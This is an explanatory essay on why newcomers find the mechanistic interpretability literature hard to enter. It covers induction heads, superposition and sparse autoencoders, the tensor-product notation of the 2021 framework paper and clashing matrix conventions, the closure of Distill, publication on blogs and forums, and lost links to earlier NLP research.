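# Barriers to entering the mechanistic interpretability literature, and the resources built to lower them

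## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what must a newcomer read?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's weights and internal activations produce its outputs. The weights are numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, so the network's builders can measure how well it performs without knowing what procedure it follows. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, which is hard for people to read. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they hoped that such reconstructions would explain safety problems in language models and perhaps help researchers anticipate new ones. Other branches of interpretability relate a model's output to parts of its input without examining its internals. Researchers still disagree about how much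 of the work that does examine internals should be called "mechanistic".

### A worked example

Suppose a text begins "Mr Dursley was thin and bold" and later reaches "Mr D". A language model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and here the name splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". The sensible prediction for the next token is "urs", because "urs" followed "D" the last time. More generally, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again.

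Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. It then keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back.

Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. A head computes how much to attend to (that is, weight) each earlier position, then copies across part of what the residual stream holds there. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using units called neurons. Together, the MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's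 learned parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

Beginners often confuse weights with activations. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they stay the same whatever text it processes. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a given text, so different texts produce different activations.

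Continuing the name requires two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a "previous token" head copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the position of "urs" contains information that "D" came before. When the model reaches the second "D", an induction head in a later layer matches it with that information and attends to "urs". It then copies "urs" towards the output, which raises that token's logit. One-layer transformers have no induction heads because an induction head needs the earlier head's information to find "urs". They copy more crudely, by attending back to tokens that could plausibly come next according to statistics learned in training.

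Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still found the right positions. This is good evidence about the models tested, but they were tiny. They had at most two layers, and the group left out MLP layers because it had made much less progress in understanding them.

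In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to larger models. They investigated whether induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, tests that disable one attention head and measure the effect. Induction heads formed in the same short window, early in training, in which in-context learning improved sharply. Altering the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved. The researchers rate the evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational in large ones. Readers can easily miss that difference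 when the result is summarized as "induction heads explain in-context learning".

### Features, circuits and superposition

The previous-token head and the induction head together form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The term goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an image classifier and proposed that networks consist of features joined by weights into circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge or a dog's head, although definitions vary. Later work extended "circuit" to cover connections between whole components such as attention heads, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains.

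Many neurons stand for more than one feature. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). Such neurons make circuits hard to trace because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

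One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The idea assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Features in perpendicular directions do not interfere with one another, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones in directions that were not all perpendicular. This causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active too, but the interference stays low because rare features seldom occur together. A large model has thousands of dimensions,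 which leaves room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions.

This shows that superposition happens in toy networks, but the group said it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. Superposition is also not the only reason a neuron can have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues ruled it out by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated features. The usual training objective for language models can favour a neuron that represents two features ambiguously over one that represents a single feature cleanly.

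The sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating superposed features. It is a small second network, trained to express the activations of the network being studied as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its first layer turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary, and its second layer rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. It also penalises large numbers in the list, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given direction is active and try to name it.

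Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports similar work done independently. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the group had trained the autoencoder only on text.

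The figures behind that result are more mixed. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active across a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes. It seems safest to treat such features as candidates that need further testing.

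### The literature in order of date

The work on image models appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that has since stopped publishing. Distill's Circuits thread was a series of short articles on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Its contributors organised the project through an open Slack channel. *Zoom In* opened the series in March 2020, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) continued it. Anthropic then published the language-model papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

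By 2025 attention had moved to attribution graphs, which describe why a model behaved as it did on a single example. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference weights as a central obstacle to getting from these graphs to an account of the whole model. Interference weights are a complication that superposition introduces into the connections between features.

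| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Distill, Circuits thread | Neurons and circuits in an image classifier |
| December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Attention-only transformers of up to two layers |
| March 2022 | Olsson and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | Induction heads in models of many sizes |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition* | More features than dimensions |
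| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* | Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer model |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Sparse autoencoders on a commercial model |
| July 2025 | Olah and colleagues, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* | From attribution graphs to whole-model analysis |

Publication dates can mislead newcomers looking for current work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, in May 2026, two years after its web version.

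The papers also depend heavily on one another. Templeton and colleagues refer readers to the 2022 superposition paper for the basic ideas, to the 2023 paper for the reasoning behind sparse autoencoders, and to a separate April 2024 update for details of training. Someone who starts with the famous recent result therefore soon ends up reading the earlier papers. Even the explanatory material has prerequisites. *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* is a guided reading meant to be accessible to people who have not read the paper it covers, but it comes with the advice that they will get more from it if they know the 2021 framework paper.

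### Research debt

Chris Olah, who co-wrote every work in the table, described this kind of difficulty before any of them was written. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. They argue that much of the effort is avoidable, a debt left by earlier researchers who stopped at the first rough version of an idea.

Olah and Carter distinguish several forms of debt, in a passage that the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page reproduces for AI safety researchers. Important ideas may lack any good explanation. Ideas may remain undigested because nobody has yet found the analogies and language that would make them simple. A field may get stuck with the first notation or abstraction somebody tried. The last form is noise, which means there are too many papers for a reader to filter or summarise easily.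 Olah and Carter think this is the main way experts experience the problem.

They explain the burden in terms of "interpretive labor", the effort needed to get an idea from one mind to another. An author can do more of this work or leave more of it to readers, but the author explains once, while every reader has to work to understand. If a researcher spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding the work of each of *N* colleagues, the total is roughly *a* + *bN*. If *a* is 20, *b* is 4 and *N* is 100, each researcher spends 420 hours. If everyone doubled the time they spent explaining, and this halved the time needed to understand each colleague's work, the total would fall to 240. As *N* grows, the reading becomes unmanageable, people retreat into specialisms, and the field fragments.

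Clear explanation saves readers effort, but the author has to do the extra work. Olah and Carter think that researchers mostly don't find it worthwhile to divert effort from new results, and that people who would like to specialise in explanation have no career path for it. They doubt that many good researchers want their work to look difficult. Their account fits the history of mechanistic interpretability better than indifference among authors does. The 2021 framework paper came with videos, interactive diagrams and an appendix on notation, and newcomers still found it hard.

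Four obstacles account for much of that difficulty. Notation is the clearest example of debt in Olah and Carter's sense, because Elhage and colleagues rewrite familiar transformer operations in a tensor formalism that many machine learning readers have never used. Place of publication fits Olah and Carter's list less neatly, but it adds to the noise because a reader who searches only journals and conference proceedings will miss papers posted on a company website or a forum.

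One sign of an undigested idea is a vaguely defined term. Olsson and colleagues admit that the earlier paper was vague about what counts as an induction head, and they adopt a new definition based on what a head does with repeated random text. The last obstacle is that methods go unwritten. Olah and Carter remark that individuals often hold a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, partly because the extra material is hard to publish in the traditional way. A newcomer can read which heads form a circuit and still have little idea how to find another circuit.

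## Why is the notation of the 2021 framework paper hard to read?

Most of the mathematics in the 2021 framework paper is matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues wrote it in an unfamiliar form. Standard descriptions of a transformer often follow the way one would write efficient code for it. The group expected the version easiest for people to interpret to look different, so they rewrote the model in equivalent equations built on the tensor product. A newcomer therefore has to learn a new operation and a new view of attention at the same time.

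### One attention head in one equation

For a text of *n* tokens, the residual stream holds a vector x_i at each position *i*. In the paper's small models, this vector typically has 768 entries. Each attention head has an attention pattern A, a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The entry A_ij is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. Each row adds up to 1, and no position gives weight to a later one.

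The usual account computes the head's output in three steps:

1. Multiply each position's vector by a matrix W_V to get a shorter "value" vector, v_i = W_V x_i, with 64 entries.
2. At each position, add up the value vectors of all positions, weighted by that position's row of A.
3. Multiply the sum by a matrix W_O, which turns 64 entries back into 768, and add the outcome to the residual stream.

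The matrices W_V and W_O act on one position's vector at a time. The pattern A does the opposite: it mixes positions and treats every entry of the vectors alike. If the vectors are the rows of a table, A multiplies the table from the left and the other two matrices multiply it from the right. The tensor product, written ⊗, puts both kinds of action into one expression. A ⊗ W means "mix the positions according to A, and apply W to the vector at each position". With Id for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the three steps become a chain that runs from right to left:

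```
h(x) = (Id ⊗ W_O) · (A ⊗ Id) · (Id ⊗ W_V) · x
```

To multiply such expressions, one multiplies the left-hand factors together and the right-hand factors together. The left-hand factors are Id, A and Id, which leave A. The right-hand factors leave W_O W_V, which the paper shortens to W_OV:

```
h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) · x
```

Id stands for matrices of different sizes here, which is a minor source of confusion. It has *n* rows in the outer brackets, one per position, and 64 rows in the middle bracket, one per entry of a value vector.

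The equation also treats each head as a separate unit, whereas the original transformer paper stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. With 12 heads of 64 entries each, the stacked vector has 768 entries. Cutting the matrix into 12 blocks, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the 12 products gives exactly the same answer. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than 12 small ones.

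### The same equation with two tokens

A small example worked by hand shows what the symbols mean. Let the first token's vector be (1, 0) and the second's (0, 1). Let A have rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the first position attends only to itself and the second attends equally to both. Let W, which stands for W_OV, have rows (0, 1) and (2, 0).

Multiplying W by the first vector gives (0, 2), and multiplying it by the second gives (1, 0). The head's output at the first position is therefore (0, 2). At the second position it is half of the first result plus half of the second, or (0.5, 1). If X is the table whose rows are the two token vectors, the calculation is A X Wᵀ, where the raised T means W is transposed, so its rows become columns.

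To get the same result from A ⊗ W, replace every entry of A with that entry multiplied by the whole of W. This block construction is called the Kronecker product, and here it gives a 4-by-4 matrix:

```
0     1     0     0
2     0     0     0
0     0.5   0     0.5
1     0     1     0
```

The two token vectors, placed one after the other, form (1, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives (0, 2, 0.5, 1), which is the two outputs end to end. The top-right block of the matrix is all zeros because the first position receives nothing from the second.

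Writing attention in this form is meant for analysis. Elhage and colleagues warn that implementing it this way would be "horribly inefficient". For a model with 768 entries per position and a context of 2,048 tokens, the Kronecker matrix would have about 2.5 trillion entries. Even merging W_O and W_V into one matrix raises the number of multiplications per token from about 98,000 to about 590,000.

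### The query-key and output-value matrices

So far A has been given in advance, but the head computes it using two more matrices, W_Q and W_K. W_Q turns the vector at each position into a "query", and W_K turns it into a "key". The score for position *i* attending to position *j* is the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*, or x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. A function called softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Standard attention also divides the scores by a constant before applying softmax. The framework's formula omits this constant, which can be absorbed into W_Q or W_K without changing the result.

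The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the query-key matrix, W_QK. It takes two vectors and returns one number, a score. The output-value matrix, W_OV, takes one vector and returns another. Together they describe everything the head does, because W_QK determines where information comes from and W_OV determines what effect it has when it arrives.

Code stores four matrices per head, and inspecting any one of them alone can mislead. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K doesn't change the model's behaviour, because only their product affects it. The same is true of W_O and W_V. Each product has 768 rows and 768 columns, but it can use at most 64 independent directions because the vectors inside the head have only 64 entries.

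The head as a whole is not linear, because the attention pattern A depends on the text and softmax is nonlinear. To work around this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. All the nonlinearity is in the patterns, which one can study separately.

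### Expanding a model into paths

A one-layer attention-only model does three things. The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, the heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the result into logits. As a product, this is

```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)
```

where Σ_h means a sum over the heads *h*. The plain Id in the middle stands for the residual stream, which carries the embedding past the heads unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets, just as u(1 + a + b)e equals ue + uae + ube, gives

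```
T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
```

This is the path expansion. It turns a product whose factors are the model's layers into a sum whose terms are complete routes from an input token to the logits. The direct term involves no head, so it moves no information between positions and can only contribute statistics about which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a head's term, A^h gives the positions the head attends to, and the matrix in brackets gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of every possible next token.

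The matrix in brackets is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. A matching table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the score for any token attending to any other. The paper calls the first table the OV circuit and the second the QK circuit, a narrower use of "circuit" than the one introduced earlier. Each entry in these tables concerns a pair of tokens, which a person can read, whereas an entry of W_V concerns a pair of unlabeled dimensions.

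The best argument for the notation is that it helps readers predict certain mistakes a model will make. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK table relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV table relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay". No table relates all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently observed mistakes of this kind in their one-layer models. Ordinary code never forms either table, so someone working from it would have little reason to expect these mistakes.

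The tables are still far too big to read in full, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each one about 2.5 billion entries. The group compares this to understanding a giant linear regression, where the method is clear but nobody can hold the whole model in their head. They looked for summaries, such as the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted group of tokens raises its own logits, which suggests copying. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure isn't conclusive, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

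Adding a second layer makes the expansion much longer. With 12 heads in each layer, it has one direct term, 24 terms for single heads and 144 for pairs. In each pair, a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. The paper calls these pairs virtual attention heads. They made little difference in the two-layer model the group studied.

The notation is hardest to read when it describes attention scores in the second layer. The query and the key may each contain information that earlier heads moved, so every term has to record two movements and a comparison. The paper writes such a term as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W and describes the whole object as a six-dimensional tensor. An induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, and the term that matters for it is Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W, where A_prev stands for a pattern that attends one token back. In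 this term, the query uses information from its own position, the key uses information from the position before its own, and W measures how well the two match. The expression is compact, but readers can only follow it once they have worked through everything before it.

Readers also have to remember that the equations leave out position information, constant offsets (biases) and layer normalisation, which rescales the input each layer takes from the residual stream. Biases are easy to restore. Most of layer normalisation can be merged into neighbouring weights, but dividing each vector by its own spread is not a linear operation, so paths through different layers are no longer directly comparable. MLP layers are a more serious gap, because their neurons apply a nonlinear function that the expansion cannot pass through. One can expand the paths leading into a neuron and, for the last MLP layer,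 the paths leading out of it, but not a path that runs through it.

### Row vectors, column vectors and a missing transpose

In the two-token example, leaving out the transpose gives A X W, which has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0.5) instead of the correct (0, 2) and (0.5, 1). The wrong table has the right shape and plausible numbers, and a computer raises no error because W, like every W_OV, is square.

The slip is easy to make because papers and code disagree about which way round a vector goes. Elhage's group treats the vector at a position as a column and puts matrices on its left, as mathematicians usually do. Much code treats it as a row and puts matrices on its right. According to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the reference notebook for a software library for mechanistic interpretability, all weight matrices multiply on the right by convention. The shapes it lists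 for the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, agree. Reversing the side also reverses the order of every product:

| Quantity | Elhage and colleagues (columns) | TransformerLens (rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of W_V for one head | 64 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| Shape of W_O for one head | 768 × 64 | 64 × 768 |
| Output-value matrix | W_O W_V | W_V W_O |
| Query-key matrix | W_Qᵀ W_K | W_Q W_Kᵀ |
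| Token to logits through one head | W_U W_O W_V W_E | W_E W_V W_O W_U |

Copying W_O W_V from the paper into TransformerLens code again causes no immediate error, but the product is a 64-by-64 matrix instead of a 768-by-768 one. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the correct matrix, so the copying test above would appear to work. Accidentally transposing the query-key matrix is also risky, because it swaps the position that attends with the position attended to.

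The framework paper itself originally contained a closely related mistake. It measured how strongly one head's output feeds into another using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The software reordered the matrices to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. As a result, one diagram showed less interaction between heads than there was. In the original diagram, two of the induction heads depended only on the previous-token head. The corrected version showed that they also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

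The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the orientation of x. Its notation appendix lists x as having one row per token, but in its formula for the attention pattern, softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x), the dimensions match only if x has one column per token. An experienced reader can work out the meaning and will barely notice, but a careful newcomer who checks the dimensions will conclude that they have misunderstood something.

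Even people who know the framework well can get matrix conventions wrong. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper and later wrote TransformerLens, was building a transformer from scratch with matrices that multiply from the left. In *Performance of Right-Facing vs Left-Facing matmuls*, a thread on the forum of the software library PyTorch, he asked why most implementations do the reverse, citing PyTorch's standard linear layer. Someone replied that this layer multiplies from the right but stores the transpose of the matrix it uses, possibly because that layout once made large multiplications much faster. Nanda answered that he had been "completely wrong" about the layer. So at least three arrangements are in use: columns with matrices on the left, rows with matrices on the right, and rows with matrices that the software stores in the column layout and transposes before use.

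The table above describes HookedTransformer, a part of the TransformerLens library. Version 3.0 of the library deprecates it in favour of TransformerBridge, which by default keeps a model's weights as the model-sharing platform Hugging Face supplies them. Anyone following an older tutorial may want to print the matrix shapes before copying a formula.

### Attempts to make it easier

The framework paper's notation appendix has a table giving the shape and meaning of each variable, and a short introduction to the tensor product with several equivalent interpretations, so readers can use whichever they prefer. There is also a set of exercises.

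This was not enough for at least one reader, who had forgotten most of what they knew about tensor products. Two days after publication, they posted a longer derivation online, following each index through the calculation. They noted that the paper's appendix already made the same point, but that they had not understood it until they wrote out the steps. They concluded that any product ABC can be rewritten as (A ⊗ C) · B. With the block construction used above, that holds only if C is transposed first, and omitting the transpose is the same mistake as in the two-token example, although a footnote in the post explains that its matrices act from the right. Another reader corrected the post's original definition of a tensor product.

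Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, replaces the symbols with drawings borrowed from physics. Each array of numbers is a shape with one "leg" per index, so a vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying along that index and summing. The number of legs left free shows what kind of object results. One example multiplies ten arrays and sums over thirteen indices. To see from the symbols that the result is a single number, the reader has to match up letters across the whole line. In the drawing, the reader can see it from the absence of free legs.

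Drawings suit attention heads well. In a drawing, the residual stream has one leg for position and another for the entries of each vector. A attaches to the position leg and W_OV to the other, so readers don't have to decide whether to multiply from the left or the right, although they still have to connect the correct end of W_OV. They also have to learn a second unfamiliar notation. Taylor reaches transformers on page 13 of a 28-page document, after material on matrix decompositions that readers can skip, and finishes with a toy induction head.

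Javier Ferrando and colleagues took a more conventional approach in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, a review that puts methods from many interpretability papers into one notation. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) teach from both the primer and the framework paper in *Formulation*, their notes for David Bau's course on the internals of language models. They remark that notation in the field "hasn't been particularly standardized" and find the primer's use of row vectors confusing for mathematicians.

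That complaint shows why no single choice will suit everyone. The primer's rows match TransformerLens code, which helps programmers, but clash with the convention that mathematicians learn first. Loftus and colleagues present both systems and ask the class to discuss whether the framework's intuitive style or the primer's concreteness is easier to follow. Their notes also use *n* inconsistently, for the length of the text in one place and the width of an attention head in another.

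All of this evidence comes from people describing their own confusion or trying to prevent other people's. It shows that the notation stopped some capable readers, but not how many gave up or whether people learn better from any of the replacements. Testing the replacements would require comparing groups of learners.

### What remains in use

The primer shows how much of the framework survives without the tensor product. *Paper Review* (2025), a blog post about the primer, reproduces its formula for the logits at the last position. Simplified, with each component's output abbreviated to a word, it is

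```
logits = Σ (head output) W_U  +  Σ (MLP output) W_U  +  (embedding) W_U
```

The first sum covers every attention head in every layer, the second covers every MLP layer, and the last term is the direct path. Each term is what one component contributes directly to the logits. Unlike the full path expansion, this decomposition works for a model of any depth, including one with MLP layers, because it uses each component's output without tracing it back to the input tokens. It therefore cannot show which earlier components shaped that output.

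Some writers still prefer the older form. Menon, for example, writes a head as a Kronecker product in a project paper on attention-only transformers because this makes the separation between moving information and transforming it easy to see. The names of the matrices are more widely used than the operator. Loftus and colleagues count W_QK and W_OV among the fundamental ideas the framework paper introduced, and the 2025 formula uses W_U with the same meaning as in 2021, though on the other side of the vector.

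Research on interference weights published since the toy model of July 2025 also uses the 2021 paper's idea of a path from a token to the logits through the residual stream, and its term "virtual weight" for the effective connection between two parts of a model. A virtual weight is the product of the earlier part's output weights and the later part's input weights. A newcomer who starts with recent papers can probably put off learning ⊗ until a paper uses it, but the matrix names and the idea of a path are harder to postpone.

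## Why did so much of the work appear on blogs, and what did that cost readers?

Someone who has learned the notation still has to find the papers, and many of the important ones never went through a journal or conference. One reason is that the journal that had published the early work on image models closed to new submissions in 2021. Another is that many of the people who entered the field around then already discussed their ideas on internet forums, and some of them thought that publishing widely would be dangerous.

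### From Distill to Anthropic's own site

Distill was a machine learning journal run by volunteers. Its founders thought that explanations, visualisations and interactive articles were held back because institutions did not see them as real scientific publications, and that a peer-reviewed journal could give them that status. Readers could adjust many of the diagrams, and some articles linked to notebooks, which are web pages of code that readers could run and change. By August 2018, about a year after its formal launch, Distill had published 12 papers and reached more than a million readers (Distill, 2018).

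Peer review took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Readers could follow the exchange between reviewers and authors, look through earlier drafts and propose corrections after publication. Few authors had the design skills the format needed, so the editors also taught authors these skills, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article.

In July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely, and the journal has not resumed. Their explanation begins with burnout (Distill, 2021). Editors with full-time jobs had spent 50 hours or more improving some of the early articles. The same editor often had to work closely with an author and then decide whether to reject the article, which both found difficult. The editors' advice also tended to come too late, after the author had settled the article's basic structure. An editor who did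 enough work to deserve co-authorship could no longer judge the article independently, and critics already complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors.

The editors also no longer believed in the journal's original purpose. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones remained unconvinced. The editors now thought most authors should ask colleagues for comments and then publish on their own websites. Authors have a strong incentive to organise such a review quickly, and the reviewers are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper. The editors doubted that journal review was very good at catching errors, but they acknowledged that it filters papers for busy readers, gives junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere, and can push groups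 at different institutions to respond to each other's criticism.

Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, who helped draft that announcement, had both worked on Distill's Circuits thread at OpenAI. Olah and several others then moved to Anthropic, which started its own series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, in December 2021. According to the Thread, the group would previously have submitted to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, they followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who built a separate website for each project. Distill's editors had recommended such sites partly because they gave authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish. The Thread has its own web address, but it is Anthropic's outlet.

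### A second community on forums and chat servers

Distill's closure explains where Anthropic published, but most of the field had no connection with the journal. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe the field's history as that of two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of language models' internals by 2016. They founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the main computational linguistics conference, ACL, had an interpretability track.

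The other community grew out of Olah's work on images and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models threatened human survival and that understanding them would reduce the risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability", one of which is the work of this community.

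Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of the mechanistic interpretability community's research circulated on blogs, the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, Slack and Discord, or at invitation-only workshops. It rarely reached arXiv or academic venues. Some members opposed publication because they feared that better understanding would speed up dangerous AI capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics.

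Saphra and Wiegreffe give no count to support "most". Both come from the older community, but they discussed the paper with Olah and Neel Nanda, two central figures in the newer one. Some important work did appear on arXiv, where Anthropic posted its papers on induction heads and superposition in September 2022. A student who searched only there would have found two of the main works but not the framework paper that introduced their vocabulary.

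### Finding and citing the work

Oderinwale (2025) points out in *Distilling Research at Scale* that search engines such as Google Scholar tend to favour PDFs from scholarly journals, which makes research published as web pages harder to find. Web pages also often lack a DOI, the permanent identifier that keeps a citation usable if the page moves. Distill registered DOIs for its articles. To do the same, an individual or small site has to pay fees, maintain records and guarantee stable hosting.

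Discussions on chat servers are harder to find than blog posts, because search engines generally do not index private conversations and outsiders have to know that a group exists before they can ask to join. Public discussion can also be awkward to cite. Saphra and Wiegreffe document part of their history with Twitter posts, which they reprinted with the authors' permission.

### Judging how far to trust it

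Distill readers could see reviewers' objections and the author's replies, while the Thread usually shows only the final text. Colleagues may have checked that text thoroughly, but a newcomer cannot tell what they objected to or whether any of them worked outside the company.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, prints citations in two colours to help readers. Orange marks books and peer-reviewed papers, and green marks everything else, including preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. Barez and colleagues warn that green does not mean unreliable, since some of this work comes from leading organisations and may have had substantial internal review. The colours are useful, but they don't distinguish an unreviewed paper that took a year from a post written in an afternoon.

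The Thread itself spans that range. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, shows 55 entries up to July 2026. Judging by their titles, 19 are "Circuits Updates", collections of short notes that the team began in 2023. In the April issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Olah and colleagues describe their 2025 piece on interference weights as an informal note with preliminary findings.

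These warnings are honest and easy to see at the top of the page, but someone who follows a link to one diagram or finds the result in another paper's bibliography is much more likely to miss them. The notes carry the same site heading as the major papers, and experienced readers tell them apart from context. At Distill, by contrast, the editors worried in 2018 that their high standards discouraged authors from sharing early results.

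### Losing touch with earlier research

NLP researchers began to complain publicly once the newer community's work reached conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others told authors that their findings were not new.

The history of activation patching shows how a connection can get lost. The method copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he". They ran the model again with "man" in place of "nurse" and copied the activation of one neuron or attention head from that run into the original run. If the probability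 of "she" fell relative to "he", that component contributed to the bias. They called the approach causal mediation analysis, a term from statistics.

In a paper two years later, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 stores facts and introduced ROME, a method for editing them. A large version of the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The group added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, which stopped the model from giving that answer. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back.

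| Step | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Meng and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Run that receives the activation | The original sentence | The sentence with a noisy subject |
| Run that supplies it | The sentence with one word changed | The original sentence |
| What the researchers measure | Shift between "she" and "he" | Recovery of "Seattle" |

The two experiments move activations in opposite directions, but the operation is the same. Meng's group knew this and cited Vig's paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Nanda's popular 2022 guide nevertheless credited activation patching to Meng's paper, although Vig's group and another led by Atticus Geiger had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. Other well-known introductions to mechanistic interpretability also began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

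Failing to credit earlier researchers is unfair to them, but newcomers are harmed more by missing their warnings. One such warning concerns probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. By 2019 NLP researchers had found that, in badly designed experiments, probes could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. That led to better baselines and to tests that intervene on the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the same criticisms apply to recent work with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Someone whose reading starts in 2021 may have to rediscover those criticisms.

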